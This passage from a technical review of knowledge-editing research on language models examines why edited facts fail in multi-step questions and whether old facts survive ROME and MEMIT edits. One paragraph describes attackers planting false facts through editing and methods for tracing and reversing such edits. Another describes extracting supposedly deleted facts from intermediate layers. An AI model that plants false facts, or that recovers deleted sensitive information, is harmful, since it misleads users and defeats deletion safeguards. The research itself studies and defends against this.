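Answering any of these questions requires some attention, because information about Barcelona has to reach the final position. Yao and colleagues studied how this transfer fails in unedited models. Using two-step questions for which LLaMA3-8B had learned both facts, they compared those it answered correctly with those it got wrong regardless of which first step led to the intermediate entity.

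| Place where they looked for the intermediate entity | Correct questions | Failed questions |
|---|---|---|
| End of the phrase that describes it | 63.1% | 48.7% |
| Final position | 67.8% | 17.7% |

In the failed questions, the entity often forms at the end of the phrase but seldom reaches the final position. When it does get there, it first appears at layer 21.1 on average, eight layers later than in correctly answered questions. Copying the vector from the end of the phrase to the final position repaired many of these failures. This is good evidence that the model often fails to move the information between positions, but it doesn't show which attention heads are responsible. It also means that some multi-step failures after an edit would have happened without the edit.

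Zhao and colleagues tested individual heads in unedited GPT-2 Large. For each of 100 two-step chains, they patched one head's output into a run with a different subject and measured how much of the original answer's lead returned. Of the model's 720 heads, 54 restored at least 1% of that lead. Among these, 14 mainly helped with the intermediate entity, 9 mainly helped with the final answer, and 31 helped with both. The median layer was 23 for the intermediate-entity heads and 31 for the final-answer heads.

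These roles are consistent with the model first finding the intermediate entity and then the answer. But Zhao and colleagues measured the effect on the intermediate entity with a separate single-step question. A head that helps GPT-2 Large answer "Spain" when asked for Barcelona's country may not help it retrieve Spain when asked for the capital of Barcelona's country. Measuring the effects on the intermediate entity and the final answer in the same two-step prompt would show whether they are connected.

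Their training experiment offers more direct evidence that attention matters after an edit. Their circuit-based method, MCircKE, trains small weight additions in only the heads and MLPs of the circuit it maps for a multi-step question. They compared it with three alternatives on 1,000 cases in GPT-2 Large:

| Components trained | Single questions | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs only | 58.85 | 26.00 |
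| All components | 61.40 | 39.30 |
| Random selection | 26.35 | 15.13 |
| Mapped circuit (MCircKE) | 73.17 | 67.73 |

Training attention along with the MLPs raises accuracy by less than three points on single questions and by 13 points on multi-step questions. This suggests that training attention helps the model use a new fact in a chain of reasoning. However, the two versions also differ in how many weights they train, and no version trains attention alone. The mapped circuit scores much higher, which shows that the choice of components matters, but it contains both attention heads and MLPs, so its score doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

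CaKE provides evidence that changing attention weights isn't always necessary. It trains the model on invented tasks that require the new fact at different points in a chain of reasoning. For an edit about a person's citizenship, one task states that the person wears green, and the model must give the citizenship of the person in green, so it uses the edited fact in the second step. In another, countries are assigned to pages in a book, and the model needs the edited fact first to find the page for the person's country. The training adds weights to the MLPs in all layers and doesn't change the attention matrices.

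CaKE raised multi-step accuracy in LLaMA3-8B to 57.3%, compared with 17.6% for ROME and 27.6% for standard LoRA fine-tuning, which uses the same kind of small weight additions. Attention may still behave differently after CaKE training because the heads receive different vectors. In one question that Yao and colleagues traced, the intermediate entity was much stronger at the final position after CaKE than after MEMIT or AlphaEdit. Changing MLPs can therefore improve what reaches the final position, even when the original problem looks like a routing failure.

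### How much the remedies gain

All four remedies improve multi-step accuracy over the edits they replace or extend. The table gives one main result for each, in percent.

| Remedy | Weights changed | Model | Earlier edit | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFMET | Shallow and deep MLPs | GPT-J | 17.04 (PMET) | 31.01 |
| CaKE | MLPs in all layers | LLaMA3-8B | 17.6 (ROME) | 57.3 |
| ACE | MLP layers with query and value neurons | Qwen3-8B | 20.78 (PMET) | 58.24 |
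| MCircKE | Heads and MLPs in the mapped circuit | GPT-2 XL | 12.50 (ROME) | 49.01 |

The rows are not directly comparable because the studies use different models, prompts and selections of questions. Yang and colleagues, for example, kept only questions that the unedited models nearly always answered correctly. The gain also depends on the baseline. In Qwen3-8B, ACE beats PMET by 37 percentage points, but it beats AlphaEdit, which reaches 45.59% and appears only in the appendix, by 13 points.

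Even on the same version of MQuAKE, two papers rank ROME and CaKE in opposite orders. Yao and colleagues report 8.8% for ROME and 63.05% for CaKE in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Zhao and colleagues report 39.03% for ROME and 35.40% for CaKE in a model they call Qwen2.5-7B, which may be the version without instruction training. The prompts may also differ. Since rankings can reverse between papers, a high score for a remedy is only limited support for its account of the mechanism.

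Some remedies also use information about the questions the edited model will be asked. MCircKE joins the facts in a chain into a multi-step prompt and maps its circuit from that prompt. An editor who changes Spain's capital would not normally know which later questions will depend on it. IFMET also needs two-step prompts, and in GPT-J it left fewer neighbouring facts unchanged (69.87%) than PMET did (78.60%).

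### When the edited fact comes first

When the edited fact is the first step of a question, the prompt names the fact's subject, so the edit can take effect immediately. The model can still fail because the edit is too strong. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, the 2024 study that traced the "controller" head, also examined a multi-step question in which, after the edit, a head wrote the edited entity rather than the final answer to the final position. In the Spain example, the model would answer "Hartford" when asked for the mayor of the capital.

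In this case the edit dominates the answer instead of being bypassed. ROME's objective makes this error likely because it optimizes a vector to make the model say "Hartford", whether or not later layers can use that vector to find Hartford's mayor. The error resembles the specificity failures that Wang and colleagues linked to excessive attention to the subject, and their patching test could show whether it has the same cause. If restoring the pre-edit attention weights let the model name the mayor, the heads had been attending too much to "Spain".

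Repeating the edit in deeper layers, a remedy for bypass, could make this error worse because it gives the new entity more chances to enter the residual stream, even when the question needs something else. Separating the two problems requires counting how often the model gives each wrong answer. Answering "Madrid" to the Barcelona question suggests a bypass, while answering "Hartford" to the question about the mayor suggests that the edit dominates.

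Some wrong answers are neither the old answer nor the edited entity. Yao and colleagues edited LLaMA3-8B to change the citizenship of the baseball player Eddie Mathews from the United States to the United Kingdom, then asked for the capital of his country. The old answer was Washington, but the model answered "Moscow" after a MEMIT edit and "Birmingham" after an AlphaEdit edit. It seems to have either failed to retain the country or recalled the wrong capital for it.

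The model can also answer without the intermediate entity if it has learned a direct link between the named subject and the final answer. Yao and colleagues selected questions that LLaMA3-8B could answer even with the first relation left out. After they used AlphaEdit to edit the fact used in the first step, about 65% of the multi-step answers changed to match the edit. In those cases the model probably went through the intermediate entity. Some of the rest may have relied on the direct link, which bypasses the edit no matter how early the edited layer is.

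### Reversed questions

After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, a reversed question would be "The famous iron tower in New York is the". The subject of the edit is now the expected answer, so its name doesn't appear in the prompt. Without the token "Tower" from that name, the model doesn't produce the edited key, and attention has no edited vector to read.

Forming the subject earlier might solve the problem for a two-step question, but not for a reversed one. The ROME update moves the MLP's output in only one direction, which the editor chose to promote "New York". Even if a vector for the Eiffel Tower formed in time and triggered the edit, the edited MLP would push the model towards "New York", when the right answer is "Eiffel Tower".

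The reversed fact needs its own key, taken from "New York", and its own value, which promotes the tower. In the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues describe the associations that ROME edits as directional, so changing a fact in both directions takes two edits. For the same reason, the edit should have little effect on the prompt "The famous iron tower in Paris is the", which the model can still complete with "Eiffel Tower".

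The multi-step studies do not measure this, because their chains all run from a named subject to an object, and Yao and colleagues leave reversed questions for later work. A test would also need the unedited model as a control. Language models often fail to reverse facts learned in ordinary training (the reversal curse), so the edit may not have caused a wrong answer. Comparing edited facts with facts that the unedited model can state in both directions would show how much of the failure is due to editing.

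## Whether the old fact survives in an edited model

After an edit to Spain's capital, GPT-J can still answer "Madrid" to a question that doesn't trigger the edit, so the model must have kept some way of producing the old fact. It is harder to tell whether a model edited to change the Eiffel Tower's location still retrieves Paris when the prompt names the tower and the edit takes effect. Holmov and colleagues argue that it does, and that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts without overwriting them. Their main evidence is that deleting one small set of weights brings back the old answers for many edits.

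### One mask for many edits

Holmov and colleagues trained a mask *K* with an entry of 0 or 1 for each weight in the edited matrix *Ŵ*. Multiplying the two entry by entry, $\hat{W} \odot K$, keeps the weights marked 1 and sets the others to zero. Setting a weight to zero removes both the edit and what the model had learned in training. For example, if the edit moved a weight from 0.20 to 0.25, masking that weight sets it to 0 rather than restoring it to 0.20.

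For ROME, they made 3,000 edits from ten relations, each in its own copy of the matrix, and trained a single mask to work on all the copies. Only the mask changed during training. Its loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}} + \max(0,\; S - 0.10) + \max\big(0,\; 3 - [\log P(o) - \log P(o^*)]\big)$$

- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the masked model's predictions are from those of the original model, and β sets its weight.
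- *S* is the share of weights that the mask deletes. The penalty starts when this share exceeds a tenth.
- The last term penalises the mask until the old answer is about 20 times as probable as the new one.

They then tested the mask on 1,700 edits of other facts from the same ten relations. For MEMIT, they edited 1,000 facts at once, trained the mask on the last edited layer, and tested it on a separate batch of 1,000 edits. All results below are percentages.

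| Method and model | Weights deleted | Old answer preferred: training edits, unseen edits | Original top prediction restored: unseen edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 83, 82 | 77 |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0 | 90, 79 | 72 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 87, 68 | 66 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 82, 74 | 78 |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 8.8 | 87, 78 | 65 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9 | 88, 70 | 60 |

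The mask can't have memorised the unseen edits, so different edits must depend on some of the same weights. But the middle column only compares the probabilities of the old and new answers, and the old answer was usually the more probable one before the edit, so anything that disables the edit will score well. In the gradient experiment by Wang and colleagues, unedited GPT-2 XL gave the old answer the higher probability on 82% to 86% of the edit prompts. If the facts here are similar, a score of 82% means that the mask disables nearly every ROME edit. The model may still not answer "Paris", because many of these old answers had a low probability even before the edit.

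The mask also doesn't fully restore the original model. In GPT-2 XL, it lowers the average perplexity after a ROME edit from 44.5 to 25.7, still above the original model's 17.8. In LLaMA-3.2, it makes the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity from 9.59 to 10.14 after ROME edits and from 10.78 to 12.53 after MEMIT edits.

The MEMIT result for GPT-2 XL suggests that the mask does more than remove part of the edit. MEMIT spreads the edit over five layers, and the mask deletes weights in only one of them, which holds about a fifth of the change. Most of the edit should therefore survive, yet the model gives the old answer in 74% of unseen cases. The original weights that the mask deletes may also have supported the new answer, or the masked layer may now make that answer less likely.

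Holmov and colleagues also tried the ROME masks on 1,000 edits from ten relations that were not in the training data. GPT-2 XL preferred the old answer in 77% of cases and LLaMA-3.2 in 59%. The small drop in GPT-2 XL, from 82%, is good evidence that its mask isn't specific to certain relations, but the 20-point drop in LLaMA-3.2 suggests that its mask partly is. The 3,000 training facts had only 236 different old answers, and the loss directly rewards those answers, so a mask could do better in training by favouring the common ones.

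Masking also reduces attention's support for the new answer, after both ROME and MEMIT edits. Holmov and colleagues conclude that the mask works by eliminating overattention, but this support would fall after any change that weakened the edit at "Tower". A better test would compare edits that the mask reverses with edits that it doesn't. If attention's support falls equally in both groups, the fall can't explain why the old answer returns.

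### Whether edits need these weights

To test whether edits need the masked weights, Holmov and colleagues kept the mask active while making new edits with ROME. The success rate fell from 98% to 38%. More than a third of the edits therefore succeeded without the masked weights, although the researchers conclude that these weights are necessary. When they applied the mask to GPT-2 XL after editing, only about 18% of edits survived. If the two measures are comparable, ROME compensated for the mask when editing some facts.

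A different editor could probably succeed more often despite the mask. Even in the output dimension where GPT-2 XL's mask deletes the most weights, a quarter of them remain, which is enough to produce any value for a single key. In the toy example from the start, the tower's key is (2, 1) and the New York row of the matrix has to return 3. ROME's simpler formula gives that row the weights 0.8 and 1.4. If the mask deletes the first weight, the row returns only 1.4. Setting the second weight to 3 would make the row return 3 again, but ROME's formula doesn't take the missing weight into account. The fall to 38% therefore shows that ROME's way of spreading an edit over the matrix depends on the deleted weights, but not that every possible edit to the layer does.

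Deleting a random tenth of the weights during editing would show how much of the fall comes from damage to the matrix in general. Holmov and colleagues don't describe such a control, but they do compare the mask with simpler ways of choosing which weights to delete after an edit:

| Weights set to zero | Share needed for the old answer to win in 90% of cases |
|---|---|
| Those that the edit changed most | under 30% |
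| The largest weights in the edited matrix | about 40% in GPT-2 XL, 50% in LLaMA-3.2 |
| Whole rows or columns | 90–100% |

Deleting the 30% of weights that changed most reverses more edits than the mask does, without training, but it removes about three times as many weights. It also requires the original matrix, and anyone who has that could put it back. The measure is easy to satisfy, since even deleting nearly the whole matrix counts as a successful reversal (last row of the table), because the rest of the model still ranks the old answer above the new one. This fits the redundancy that Hochman and colleagues found in unedited models.

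Holmov and colleagues also argue that the mask doesn't simply target the largest changes, since only 18% of the weights it deletes in GPT-2 XL are among those that ROME changed a lot. They also cite an average change of 18.47 over all weights and 1.85 over the deleted ones. These numbers are probably totals or norms, because they are far too large to be average changes in single weights. A total or norm would be smaller for the deleted tenth of the weights even if those weights had changed as much as the rest, so the 18% figure is better support for the claim.

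### Removable edits and surviving facts

Reversing an edit can't by itself show that the edited model still retrieves the old fact. ROME adds a single term to one matrix, so subtracting that term restores the original model exactly, whether or not the edited model still retrieved the old fact.

The toy matrix makes this clear. Before the edit, the tower's key returns 3 for Paris and 1 for New York. Suppose the editor now chooses the value (0, 3), so that the edited matrix writes nothing at all for Paris:

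$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1.2 & -0.6 \\ 0.8 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.2 & 0.4 \\ 0.8 & 1.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The key (2, 1) now returns (0, 3). If later layers depended on this matrix for Paris, the edited model could not retrieve the fact when asked about the tower. But subtracting the added term restores the 3 for Paris, so the edit can be reversed even though the old fact was not active in the edited model.

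The shared mask also cancels the added term, though less exactly, so the same limit applies. Its success on unseen edits shows that ROME's added terms have something in common, but it is much weaker evidence about the old facts, which would return however researchers disabled the edits. To support the claim of suppression, researchers need signs of the old fact in a run where the edit is still working. The later layers keep their original weights, so they could still supply Paris, but Cao and colleagues found that attention and MLPs in the middle layers weaken the old answer after a successful edit.

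Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026), in *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, define reversibility by the model's behaviour and don't require the original weights to return. They edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with ROME and MEMIT, then reverted the edits. Most models stayed stable throughout, but a few collapsed with ROME. Whether a successful revert is evidence that the old fact survived depends on how the revert works. If the revert is another edit that writes the old answer back into the model, the model would give that answer even if the first edit had erased every trace of the fact.

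### Reversal from the edited weights alone

An attacker could use editing to plant false facts in a model, and a user who downloads the model may have neither the original weights nor any idea of what changed. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) developed a way to reverse such edits using only the edited matrix. They split the matrix by singular value decomposition, which Xie and colleagues applied to attention heads, and delete the terms with the largest singular values. The term added by a ROME edit should be among these, because the edit makes the new answer so prominent.

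In GPT-2 XL, the strongest term closely resembles ROME's added term, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. The similarity is 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in Llama3-8B, where the edit is spread over several strong terms. The table shows how often, in percent, the next word matched the original model's after Youssef and colleagues deleted up to 15 terms.

| Model | Match after deleting one term | Best match (terms deleted) | New answer still given |
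|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1 | 94.5 (11) | 1.3 |
| GPT-J | 32.3 | 80.0 (14) | 2.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 5.5 | 80.0 (15) | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9 | 62.9 (13) | 26.1 |

The method is better at removing the new answer than at restoring the original output. In GPT-J, the new answer remains in 2.3% of cases, but in about 18% the model gives neither the new answer nor its original next word. The old facts aren't necessarily gone in those 18% of cases, because the deleted terms also contained part of the original matrix.

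A matching next word also does not always mean that the original answer has returned. In one example, GPT-J originally continued "Malha, in" with "the state of São" and after the reversal with "the north of the country". The answers differ, but the next word matches because both begin with "the". In another example, Llama3-8B originally gave Doug Paisley's citizenship as Canadian, an edit changed it to Belgian, and after the reversal the model gave the United States. But the wider distribution of predictions does move back towards the original. Its average divergence from the original model fell from 6.04 to 0.01 in GPT-2 XL and from 8.99 to 1.53 in Qwen2.5-7B.

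Other editing methods are harder to reverse this way. For single MEMIT edits, the best match was 55% in Qwen2.5-7B and 75% in Mistral-7B, and for batches of 1,000 it fell to 47% and 67%. AlphaEdit's edits don't stand out among the strongest terms, so Youssef and colleagues had to delete far more of them. In GPT-2 XL, they deleted 475 terms per edited matrix for a match of 81%. In Llama3-8B, they deleted 2,162, more than half of the terms in each matrix, for a match of 64%. The model's original next word often returned anyway, so producing it must take surprisingly little of these matrices.

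### Recovery with the weights unchanged

*The Truth Beneath the Tokens* comes closer to testing whether old facts survive, because it leaves the added term in place. Its method, MEMENTO, learns a short prefix that steers an edited model back to its earlier answers. The prefix can be either vectors, which require access to the model's internals, or ordinary text. The researchers trained it on 1,000 edited facts and tested it on 1,000 others, in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama3-8B-Instruct.

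With the vector prefix, the edited model's top prediction matched the original model's on 80.07% of the held-out facts, averaged over the three models and five editing methods. Averages for each combination of model and editing method ranged from 72% to 86%. In the same tests, the shared mask averaged about 73%, and the text prefix averaged 49.0%, with a range of 43% to 56%.

The result partly addresses the problem of copying, because a single prefix is used for 1,000 new facts and can't contain all their answers. The prefix could still make answers that are common in CounterFact more likely, but most of the information about a particular subject has to come from the model.

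The prefix also transfers between editing methods. When the researchers trained it on models edited with one method and tested it on models edited with another, the match fell only slightly, to an average of about 79%. However, the five methods (MEMIT, AlphaEdit, PRUNE, RECT and CoME) all compute their keys and values in the same way and change the same layers. They differ mainly in how they form the final update. The test didn't include ROME or fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that the prefix works for edits in general.

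The prefix might also transfer simply because it helps unedited models too. Those models answered 55.1% of prompts correctly with the prefix and 35.8% without it, a relative gain of 53.9%. The prefix therefore acts partly as a general aid to recall.

The prefix seems to help models find the answer, but some of that gain probably comes from making them state an answer straight away. A model can continue a prompt like "Dodge Monaco, created by" with "the same team that created the original Dodge Viper", which doesn't name the maker. The share of outputs that begin with the expected answer rose from 21.1% to 50.9%, much more than the share that a language model acting as judge marked correct.

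This gain is hard to reconcile with the main result. In unedited Llama3-8B, the prefix trained on MEMIT edits raised the share of outputs that begin with the expected answer from 29.1% to 71.8%, so it must have changed the beginning of at least 42.7% of outputs. With the same prefix, the edited and unedited models have nearly identical vectors at the final position (a cosine similarity of 0.987), so they should mostly give the same answers. The edited model with the prefix should then match the original model without it on about 57% of prompts at most, but the reported figure is 84%. The original model may also have received the prefix in that comparison, or the two tests may have used different facts. If both models had the prefix, the 80.07% average measures how well the prefix cancels an edit, rather than how often the model returns to its original answers.

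Measurements inside the models support the idea that the prefix cancels the edit by changing the subject's key. The prefix doesn't alter the weights, but in MEMIT-edited models it reduced what the edit's weight changes add at the last subject token by 82% in GPT-2 XL, 87% in GPT-J and 64% in Llama3-8B. Support for the old answer then grew in the later layers, at about the same depth as in the unedited model.

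Cancelling the edit is not enough to recover a fact, because the reduction was about as large for facts that the prefix failed to recover. The successful recoveries are good evidence that the edited weights can still produce many old facts when the edit is mostly inactive, which is also how the Barcelona question brings back Madrid. But they don't show that the model retrieves Paris on the plain prompt, where the edit acts at full strength.

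### Old answers in the intermediate layers

The most direct place to look for a surviving fact is in the edited model's intermediate vectors on the edit prompt. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) did this in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* They tried to delete facts from GPT-J by using ROME to make it output the word "dummy" instead of the answer, then used the logit lens to collect 20 candidate words per fact from the intermediate layers. The deleted answer was among them for 38% of 587 facts the model had known. With only one candidate, they still found the answer 18% of the time.

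This is better evidence that the old fact survives than reversing the edit, because the edit was active and the researchers changed neither the weights nor the prompt. But a list of 20 words can include the right answer by chance. For a question about someone's native language, a list of 20 common languages would usually include the answer. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 18%. Searching for the answers to facts that GPT-J had never known would show how many hits to expect by chance.

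Patil and colleagues also tested edits that replace the old answer with a false one, as in the running example. After these edits, the old answer was among the 20 candidates for 99% of the CounterFact facts, with both ROME and MEMIT, so the edits appear to have hidden almost nothing. The search was about equally successful in a copy of GPT-J that a failed fine-tuning attempt had left unchanged.

Other results make that figure hard to accept. For facts from zsRE, the same search found the old answer after only 21% of ROME edits, although it did so after 90% of MEMIT edits. In Llama-2-7B, it found the old answer after 65% of ROME edits on CounterFact. Friedman and Song later saw many features of the old answer disappear from the late layers of an edited Gemma model. The rate would also be close to 100% if the search had counted the new answer by mistake, since the new answer should nearly always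 be among the candidates. Counting the two answers separately at each layer would settle the question.

A failed search doesn't show that the fact is gone. Patil and colleagues changed the editing objective so that the intermediate layers would favour no particular word. For ROME edits to GPT-J, the two logit lens searches found the deleted answer in only about 2% of cases. But when they rephrased the question and sampled 20 answers, the old answer still appeared 28% of the time.
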